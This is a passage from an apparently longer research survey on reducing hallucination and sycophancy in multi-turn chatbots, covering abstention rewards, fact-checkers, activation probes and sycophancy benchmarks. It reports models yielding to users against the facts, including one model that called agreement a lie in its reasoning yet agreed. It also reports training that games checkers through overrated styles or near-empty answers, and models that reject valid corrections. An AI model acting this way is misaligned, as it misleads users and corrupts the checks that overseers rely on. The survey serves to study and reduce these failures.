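AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 had higher accuracy and precision than a fixed reward of 0.2. At higher levels of abstention, the adaptive reward's advantage mostly disappears, and answering more questions again means answering them less reliably.

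Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions, which worked for Shi, Zhao and Song in maths. When these made up 30% of the RL data, an agent without the initial SFT abstained on 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The agent with SFT abstained on only 1.8%. The right proportion seems to depend on what the model has already learned, so a developer can't assume that the 10% that worked in maths will work elsewhere.

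In the researchers' "multi-turn" setting, the turns are searches, and each task is one question from one user. The other training experiments here also pose single questions. RLAAR tested abstention over several user messages, but only when the user had not yet supplied a needed fact. Testing only single questions could understate the benefit of training, since abstaining early also protects later turns. It could also overstate the benefit, if an invented figure already in the conversation makes the model too confident to abstain. Testing the second possibility would require putting a wrong answer in the conversation history and checking whether the trained model still abstains.

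### How often deployed models abstain

AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions, measures guessing in the models people use. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025. Like TruthRL's reward, its main score rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and does not change with abstentions. At launch, even the leading models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones.

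The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions the model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly in September 2026 and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It failed to answer 32.8% correctly, so the share of all questions that it answered wrongly was

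0.726 × 32.8% ≈ 23.8%

About 24% of its replies were wrong, not 73%. The company also reports that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions, 2.4 percentage points more than its correct and wrong answers combined. The difference may be answers that were only partly correct.

The hallucination rate can also exaggerate changes between models. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so about 22.0% of its replies were wrong. The newer model's hallucination rate was 9 points higher, but its share of wrong answers rose by less than 2 points. Its share of correct answers rose by about the same amount, which left the main score unchanged. Because it gave more wrong answers, the newer model was slightly worse for an operator whose customers act on them, despite its higher accuracy.

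A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model and must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. On a later version, two Gemini 4 models have rates of 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Some recent commercial models therefore rarely guess when they don't know, although the leaderboard can't show whether training rewards, instructions or something else made them cautious.

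## Fact checkers used before each reply or as a training reward

TruthRL could reward abstention because every training question had a known answer. A typical chatbot reply makes many claims and rarely has a reference answer to compare them with. A fact checker can instead look for evidence for each claim. An operator can run the checker before each reply reaches the user and remove or rewrite any claims that fail, or a developer can use the checker's scores as the reward in RL.

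### Checking a conversation claim by claim

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, built a checker for conversations in which each reply should rest on a retrieved document. A language model carries out these steps at every turn:

1. It splits the reply into claims. It reads the earlier conversation to work out what words like "it" refer to, and also lists claims that a sentence takes for granted.
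2. It looks for support for each claim in the document and in a list of claims from earlier replies.
3. It labels each unsupported claim as contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (such as an opinion) or an abstention.
4. It adds the supported and out-of-scope claims to the list for later turns.

In turn 2 of the refund conversation, the checker should label "five business days" as lacking evidence and keep it off the list. The figure would then still lack support in turn 4, because the chatbot's earlier mistake couldn't serve as evidence. But the list contains only claims from the assistant's replies, so a statement that the headphones arrived 20 days ago would also lack support unless the operator added the customer's words.

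Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore, an earlier method that checks each claim separately against a document, and with a single prompt asking a model to judge the whole reply. With GPT-5 as the model, VISTA classified 79.5% of turns correctly on FaithDial, the largest of four benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for FActScore and 64.7% for the single prompt. On another benchmark, AIS, VISTA was right only 60.2% of the time, barely more often than the other two.

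The benchmarks' labels are doubtful. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 of the turns and disagreed with the original label on 26.4% of them, usually because they found something unverifiable that the first annotators had accepted. Against the new labels, VISTA with GPT-5 was right on 92.5% of turns and 81.5% of claims. Always choosing the most common label would score 83.3% on turns but only 47.1% on claims, so the turn result is less impressive.

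Under these turn scores, a reply counts as unverifiable if it contains even one opinion or abstention. A filter that checks replies before they are sent would need a different rule, or it would block "I don't know".

VISTA's default version is poor at detecting when a chatbot contradicts itself, because step 2 uses the list of claims but not the conversation. Without the conversation, a claim that the assistant has a brother in the city and another that his home is elsewhere could be about two different brothers. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 500 dialogues without documents, half of which contained a contradiction. With GPT-5, the default version found 15% of the contradictions, and adding the full conversation to steps 2 and 3 raised this to 86%. The single prompt found 87%, with fewer false alarms, so splitting replies into claims had no advantage for GPT-5 in this test.

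Lewis and colleagues designed VISTA to grade conversations. They didn't test it as a live filter, and they leave its use as a training reward to future work.

### Draft, check and revise

A system that checks replies before sending them needs a way to handle claims that fail. In chain-of-verification, as *PAVE* (2026) describes it, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them independently and then revises the draft. *PAVE* instead extracts relevant facts from retrieved passages and checks whether they support the draft's conclusion.

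Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, make doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. The model splits its draft into claims and outputs a confidence score for each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. An uncertain "born on July 24, 1897" could become "born in 1897". The model then joins the remaining claims into a new answer.

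To measure how much a revision loses, the researchers score a claim about a person by how far it narrows down who that person could be:

information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The claim "born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim loses all of it.

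Goren and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions about other subjects, comparing error rates at equal levels of retained information. On average, making doubtful claims vaguer gave an error rate 21% lower than deleting them on the biographies and 13% lower on the other questions. Asking the model to revise each doubtful claim achieved much of this improvement, since the full method's error rate was only 7 to 8% lower. Chain-of-verification did badly with GPT-5.2, with an error rate 21 percentage points higher on biographies and 40 points higher on the other questions.

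All of these were single requests, and the check relied on the model's own confidence instead of a source. A model may be confident in a phrase as common as "five business days". Even if the check caught the phrase and changed it to "within a few weeks", the shop's policy still wouldn't support the answer. A customer-service chatbot would need to check its answer against the policy and say that the policy gives no processing time.

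### Choosing the best of several drafts

A system can also write several drafts and send the one the checker scores highest. The seven-model system in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* does this in multi-turn conversations, using GPT-4o-mini to score each draft from 0 to 1 by how well the supplied passages support it.

On answerable questions, the selected drafts scored 0.785 overall, compared with 0.760 for drafts chosen at random, and faithfulness rose from 0.922 to 0.998. But the best single model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.782 with example answers in its prompt, almost as high as the selected drafts. The system's lead over single models probably came more from a rule that returned "I don't have an answer" whenever a question came with no passages. The team used this rule because none of the test's 97 unanswerable questions came with any. A real search would usually return something, even if it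 was irrelevant.

On questions too vague to answer, the selected drafts scored slightly lower than GLM-4.6's (0.367 against 0.381). The researchers suggest that the judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a clarifying question.

Choosing drafts by a checker's score also makes that score less trustworthy, because some drafts are chosen only because the checker mistakenly scored them too high. When GPT-4o-mini both selected and graded the answers, it scored their faithfulness at 0.98 across the whole test, while the competition's judges scored it at 0.93.

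A checker's false acceptances matter most on hard questions, where fewer of the model's drafts are grounded. Suppose a checker accepts every grounded draft and 10% of ungrounded ones, and the system writes drafts until one passes. If half of the model's drafts are grounded, the accepted draft is grounded 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91% of the time. If only 5% are grounded, the figure falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) = 34%.

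### Why rewarding precision alone produces empty answers

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. A training reward based on it penalizes wrong claims but not missing ones. Suppose a model can make one safe claim, such as that the shop has a refund policy, that is 99% likely to be right. It can also add nine useful claims, each independently 80% likely to be right. The table gives the expected reward for a short answer and a full answer under three rules.

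| Reward | Safe claim only | All ten claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims / all claims | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Supported claims / (all claims + 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The first and third rules favour the empty answer, but the second favours the full one because the extra 1 in the denominator lowers a short answer's score more than a long one's.

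In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the third rule on two small models. They also tried a combined reward that gave 50% of its weight to grounding, 40% to covering the key points of a good answer and 10% to whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's. Other language models had listed the key points for each question in advance. The coverage score runs from 0 to 1.

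| Model and reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Combined | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

With the grounding reward, the second model made fewer than half as many claims and covered less than half as much of what the questions required. Part of its improvement in grounding must come from brevity, since a shorter answer has fewer claims that could be ungrounded. The combined reward improved both grounding and coverage, but it improved grounding less than the grounding reward did. With a reward for coverage alone, Qwen3-4B made 36 claims per answer, and only 9.7% of its answers were fully grounded.

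### Two rewards based on retrieved evidence

At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined precision with detail and relevance. If F of an answer's T claims have support, the answer earns

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · win

where "win" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The numbers λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. VeriScore, a checker that searches the web for evidence about each claim, supplies F and T.

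The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on 3,000 synthetic questions and then with GRPO on 4,000 more. The table gives averages over six sets of single-turn questions that call for long answers. The win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
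| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then RL on precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT, then RL on precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| SFT, then RL on precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then RL on all three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |

The main model was trained on precision and relevance, without the detail term. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. It also gave 23% more supported claims than the original, and GPT-4o rated it slightly more helpful.

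RL on precision alone didn't shorten the answers here, probably because of the extra 1 in the denominator, but it did make them less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this problem worse.

The main model had similar precision to DPO and a win rate 17 points higher. RL on precision alone is a fairer comparison with DPO, because the researchers chose the DPO pairs by precision and similar length, without considering relevance. The model trained this way still did better than DPO on all three measures, with a win rate 6 points higher.

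Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the reply and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and gathered up to ten pages for each prompt in advance. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole reply with the most relevant passages, without splitting it into claims.

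These are their results for Qwen3-8B on single questions. The hallucination rate is the percentage of claims that are wrong in long answers, and the percentage of replies that are wrong for short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a reference model's.

| Training | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
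| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| RL, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| RL, no-contradiction reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

In biographies, the no-contradiction reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The answers became much shorter because the model dropped mostly false claims. On short questions, much of the improvement came from the model declining to answer.

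This outcome depended on limiting how far training changed the model. When the model was tied too loosely to its original version, it earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative replies. The researchers also stopped training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the model stayed helpful. Their VeriScore baseline apparently had no relevance term, so its low AlpacaEval score isn't evidence against Meta's full reward.

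Not contradicting the evidence is also a weaker requirement than being supported by it. "Five business days" contradicts nothing in the shop's policy, so it would earn the full reward if the policy were the only evidence. A chatbot that must stay within supplied documents would need a reward that requires support, like the one Wang and colleagues use, although that kind of reward creates more pressure towards short answers.

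### Detectors that read the model's activations

Searching for evidence is slow, and a model's internal state may already contain signs that a claim is invented. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Their simplest probe gives each token the score

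p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the token's activations near the end of the network, and w and b are learned weights. The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for the entities in about 25,000 answers, most of them long. A stronger version also trains an adapter on the model.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe scored an invented entity higher than a real one 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the probe with the adapter. The figure was 71% for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. With a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of real entities, the probe with the adapter caught 72% of the invented ones. Some of its apparent errors may be labelling errors, because when the researchers planted false facts in Wikipedia passages, their labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of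 the unchanged entities.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe as a filter on short factual questions, stopping the answer and replacing it with "I don't know" when any token scored too high. This raised accuracy on the questions Llama still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use. The probes also learn to detect factually false claims rather than claims unsupported by a particular document, so they might not flag an invented but ordinary refund time.

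### One detector in both uses

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on Gemma-3-12B both during generation and as an RL reward. One pair of probes finds claims in a long answer and estimates whether each is a hallucination. When a claim looks like a hallucination, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. A second pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections.

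In training, these scores are the main part of the reward, multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic. During generation, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The system takes the action used in most of them and picks the response with the highest probe score for that action. It can insert this response into the answer before the model continues, or store it separately.

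| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model, no detector in use | 10% |
| Original model, detector on, corrections inserted | about 31% |
| Trained model, detector on, corrections stored separately | 31% |
| Trained model, detector on, corrections inserted | 58% |

On this model, using the detector during generation helped more than training alone, and combining them helped most. But the comparison is unfair to training because the reward graded only the model's responses to flagged claims, not its first drafts, so the 10% is a side effect. Rewarding grounded first drafts, as the two rewards based on retrieved evidence do, might have helped more.

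Of the 58 points, only 13 came from fixing flagged claims. Another 35 came from the model hallucinating less in the text after inserted corrections. This fits my expectation that early checks help more than late ones, although the effect was within one long answer, not across turns. The model may also have become more cautious, since answers with inserted corrections made 7% fewer claims. The trained model without the detector made as many claims as the original, so its improvement didn't come from saying less.

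The detector still missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 15% of its alarms were false. When the detector caught a hallucination, the model corrected it 22% of the time, retracted it 36% of the time and handled it badly 42% of the time.

### When training exploits the checker

If a checker wrongly accepts a reply during use, the mistake affects that reply and perhaps later ones that build on it. In training, the same mistake changes the model. Suppose all four replies in a GRPO group contain an invented figure, but the checker misses the one in the fourth. That reply gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had no invented figure. The model then writes more replies of that kind, so the checker can make the same mistake more often. Using a checker to choose among drafts also exploits its mistakes, but only in drafts that the model already tends to write.

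Chen, Asai and colleagues found problems with several rewards. When they rewarded the share of claims that no passage contradicted, the model produced true but less relevant statements. When the verifier instead rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model adopted styles that the verifier overrated. Errors barely affected the scores from a general quality judge. In one reply, correcting a false statement raised the score by 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training on that judge's scores raised the hallucination rate in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

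Grading the trained model with a different checker can reveal such exploitation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this for relevance, using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the final test. But they measured precision with versions of VeriScore in both training and the final test, and no people checked the answers. Some of the 23-point gain could therefore come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts.

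Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn wording that the probes scored too highly. They found little sign of this after 360 training steps, but warn that further training might change that. Their final grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, had also labelled the data for the probes, so it could share some of the probes' errors.

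All these training and detector results come from tests on single questions. A conversation would give a model new ways to exploit a checker. VISTA, for instance, adds opinions to the list of claims that can support later replies. A model trained on VISTA's scores might learn to say "I believe refunds take about five business days" in one turn and state the figure as fact in the next.

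## Keeping to the facts when the user pushes back

In the refund conversation, the customer accepts everything the chatbot tells her. But when a user objects, agreeing with them can mean contradicting the sources. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user at the expense of the truth. This kind of error starts with the user, unlike the errors a model carries forward from its own replies.

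Suppose another customer tells the same shop's chatbot that his sealed headphones came 40 days ago. The chatbot correctly answers that he has missed the 30-day return limit. He replies that the limit is 60 days. If the chatbot apologizes and tells him to send the headphones back, it makes a wrong concession, because he has given no evidence against the policy.

He then checks his email and writes that the parcel came 25 days ago. The chatbot would be wrong to still refuse the return because he first said 40 days, since the delivery date has to come from him. A grounded reply would tell him that the limit is 30 days, not 60, and that he can return the headphones because 25 days is within it.

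Tests of a method should check both whether the chatbot abandons correct answers when the user pushes back and whether it refuses to correct wrong ones. A test for only one of these errors could give a perfect score to a chatbot that never changes its answer or to one that always agrees.

### How many turns a model holds out

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. In 100 of them, the model has to defend an assigned position on a debatable question while the user repeats the same disagreement four times without giving a reason. In another 200, the user's question assumes a stereotype. The remaining 200, which are the most relevant to grounding, begin with a question that assumes something false. The user then expresses doubt, repeats the claim more confidently, offers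 an anecdote and finally expresses disbelief.

GPT-4o judges whether each reply keeps to the expected position. "Turn of Flip" is the average number of turns before a model first departs from that position, up to 5. "Number of Flips" counts how often the model switches between keeping to the position and departing from it. A model that keeps to the position for two turns, gives it up, returns to it and gives it up again has a Turn of Flip of 2 and a Number of Flips of 3.

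The researchers tested 17 models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Larger models and reasoning models generally kept their position for more turns. In debates, Qwen2.5-7B lasted 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times, while the 72B version lasted 4.90 turns and almost never changed sides. On questions containing false assumptions, no model lasted more than 3.21 turns on average. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When asked directly about the false assumptions they had missed, models correctly said they were false in 51 to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

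The evidence is mixed on whether alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give replies people prefer, makes sycophancy worse, though Hong and colleagues conclude that it does. They compared six models before and after this training. After one objection in a debate, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B kept its assigned position in 94% of replies and the tuned version in 45%, but the difference was small for three larger models, and Qwen2.5-72B improved from 89% to 100%. Five of the six tuned models gave in sooner on stereotypes, but four of the six held out longer on false assumptions. The untuned models also tended to repeat the same output in debates, which this kind of test can't distinguish from firmness.

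### Answering as "Andrew"

The researchers also tried prompts meant to reduce sycophancy. The one that worked best in debates had the model reason as a third person called Andrew, an idea from research on people who talk to themselves in the third person. The table gives the average number of turns the model held its position, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the Andrew prompt.

| Model | Debate | False assumptions |
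|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 → 4.02 | 1.93 → 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 → 4.56 | 1.45 → 1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 → 4.83 | 2.92 → 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 → 4.74 | 2.92 → 3.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 → 4.83 | 3.21 → 3.42 |

The paper's largest reported reduction in sycophancy, 63.8%, matches Qwen2.5-7B's gain in debates (3.19 turns) divided by the 5-turn maximum. The gain was much smaller for models that already resisted pressure well. On false assumptions, the choice among the four anti-sycophancy prompts made no statistically significant difference for nearly all the models. There is thus little evidence that the prompt helps weak models stay factual, although it does help them keep to an assigned role.

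### Longer pressure on newer models

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes 100 questions with false assumptions from the same source and extends the conversations to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who is sure of the false claim, reads each reply and finds a new argument against it. The tested model "collapses" when it states the false claim as generally true in its own voice. The first column shows how often the model failed to give the correct fact in its first reply, and the other two columns include those cases.

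| Model | Wrong from the start | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

With SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts, DeepSeek gave in within five turns in only 20% of conversations, so a user who responds to the model's arguments is much harder to resist. However, few real users would argue for 25 turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. Its verdicts on false assumptions matched a person's 86% of the time.

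In one conversation, DeepSeek correctly explains that stoplights detect the metal in cars, then agrees in turn 12 that stoplights weigh the cars. In its written reasoning, it had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of the reply. The correct fact was still in DeepSeek's reasoning in 76 of the 92 cases where it gave in to the user, so retrieving the fact again would probably not have helped in those 76 cases.

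Several current models do well against a single objection. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test on engineering problems about structural forces, a student shows the model a correct solution and insists that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 76.0%. All four confirmed correct solutions more often than they solved the problems themselves. A model that approved all work would score 100%, so these figures don't show how well the models recognize real mistakes.

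### Reminders and instructions

If pressure builds up over a conversation, repeating an instruction might work better than giving it once. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared the two in a pilot study, *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They created nine simulated users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three conditions: periodic grounding prompts, a one-time safety instruction, and no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs in each of the 27 conversations, on a scale from −1 to 4.

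Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). With nine pairs, a p-value of 0.0078 (4/512) is possible only if the score fell for at least eight of the nine users, so the effect was consistent within this group. But periodic grounding and the one-time instruction differed by only 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 in favour of the reminders to 0.18 against them. The pilot gives no reason to prefer reminders to a single instruction.

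Nine invented users can't represent the people who use a chatbot, and no person checked the scores. The judges may also have reacted to style. The researchers hid the instructions from them, but a simple classifier still identified the condition from the chatbot's text in 15 of 27 conversations, compared with 9 expected by chance.

A larger test shows that instructions can strongly affect current models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 390 conversations in which a simulated user sends five messages and presses for agreement, praise or one-sided advice. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed in 26 to 64% of conversations. A prompt telling them to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The ordinary rates probably overstate how often models yield in everyday use, because the researchers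 favoured scenarios that another model had failed.

The accuracy prompt also made models colder. In 41.8% of 110 further conversations, Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about themselves, or overrode their choices, up from 5.5% without it. A longer prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this, but left Gemini's sycophancy rate at 24.9%. The researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

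### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Instead of reminding a model to resist, developers can train it to answer as if the user had expressed no opinion. At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this in three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers add a sentence to the question in which the user prefers a wrong answer.
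3. SFT trains the model to give its original answer to the changed question.

A second version trains the model's activations instead of its words. It moves the activations for the changed question closer to those for the original, over the final tokens that both prompts share.

The researchers compared both versions with DPO and with SFT on older data. DPO trained the model to prefer the answer it gave without the user's opinion in the prompt over the answer it gave with it. The older SFT data used answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. "Resisted" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong answer, and "accuracy" is its score without any opinion in the prompt.

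| Training | Gemma 3 27B: resisted | Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resisted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| SFT on older data | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| Consistency of words | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Consistency of activations | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |

SFT on older data lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points. The word-based version of consistency training is also SFT, so this comparison supports using fresh answers from the model itself rather than a different kind of training. Consistency training improved Gemini by only 3 points, partly because it already resisted pushback well. DPO worked best on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B.

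These are single questions with the opinion stated at the start, so they don't show whether the training helps when a user objects to an answer the model has already given. The method also assumes the original answer is good. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later work in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

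### Refusing a correction that is right

The user in the DeepMind test always prefers a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every user would look ideal. That model would rightly ignore the headphone customer's claim about a 60-day limit, but it would also ignore his corrected delivery date. SYCON-Bench and *SPINE* have the same gap because they never count a change of position as correct. The workshop pilot scored only how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, so it couldn't detect when the chatbot wrongly refused to agree either.

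*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors. When a model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. When the first answer is wrong, the model receives a note with real evidence. The researchers used DPO to train four small open models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. A good method would lower yielding to pressure and raise acceptance of evidence.

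| Questions | Trained to resist: yielding | Accepting evidence | Trained for both: yielding | Accepting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known people and works | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact verification | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Across four models and four sets of questions, training models to resist pushback made them yield less in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept evidence, either as a reference note or in the user's own words, though sometimes by only a point or two. The other four cases were all Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more after it. Training models both to resist pushback and to accept evidence helped, but didn't reliably achieve both. SFT and direct changes to the models' activations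 had similar trade-offs.

The same evidence also persuaded all four untrained models less often, by 7 to 15 points on average, when the user presented it as a personal belief. So a customer who correctly paraphrases the policy may find it harder to correct the chatbot than one who pastes the text.

Current commercial models differ widely in how readily they change an answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion was attributed to a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were right and half wrong, so Opus rejected many valid corrections, while Sonnet accepted nearly everything attributed to a reliable source, including wrong answers. Prompts against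 sycophancy reduced acceptance of both right and wrong suggestions. However, the models could not check the sources, and some distrust of an unnamed expert is reasonable.

Pulipaka and colleagues found no such stubbornness in 55 of their scenarios, in which the user supplies valid new evidence partway through. All eight models took the evidence into account, even with the accuracy prompt. This result is less convincing than it seems, because the first answer was often already right. The same scenarios reveal a flaw in counting reversals. When the researchers applied SYCON-Bench's method to GPT-5.6 Luna's replies, they counted a flip in 25 of the 55 conversations, although the new evidence warranted a change of position.

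Even an objection without evidence can help if it makes the model check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them that their answers seemed wrong. If a model is right with probability a, abandons right answers at rate k and corrects wrong ones at rate c, its accuracy changes by

change = (1 − a) · c − a · k

Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% accuracy. When its replies were limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, so accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make reconsidering look worse than it is.

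Whether objections improve accuracy depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it abandons, objections lower accuracy when it starts above c / (c + k), which is 76% at the rates for long replies. A shop's chatbot with the same rates and a starting accuracy of 95% would lose about 11 points if customers challenged every answer. It should reread the policy when a customer objects, but change its answer only if the policy or a new fact from the customer supports the change.

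## Costs per conversation and costs of training

Most inference-time methods are cheap to set up but add tokens, model calls and delay to each turn. For example, a chatbot that rereads the policy whenever a customer objects uses extra tokens in every such conversation. With training, the operator pays up front and usually adds nothing per turn, but has to pay again when it changes the base model, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with.

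If training costs F and an inference-time method adds c to the cost of each conversation, the two cost the same after

break-even number of conversations = F / c

Suppose training costs $500 and rewriting adds $0.002 a turn, or $0.012 over a six-turn conversation. The two methods then cost the same at about 41,700 conversations. If the operator changes its base model every six months and has to retrain each time, training is cheaper only above about 230 conversations a day. This comparison holds only if both methods work equally well and the trained model costs as much to run as the untrained one.

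### The same calculation at 2026 prices

Li and colleagues trained RLAAR on eight A100 GPUs. Renting that many for a day costs $536 at the $2.79 per GPU-hour listed in Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*, or $265 at the $1.38 that Massed Compute charged in October 2026, according to *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). Prices for the newer H100 also vary. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53 in mid-October.

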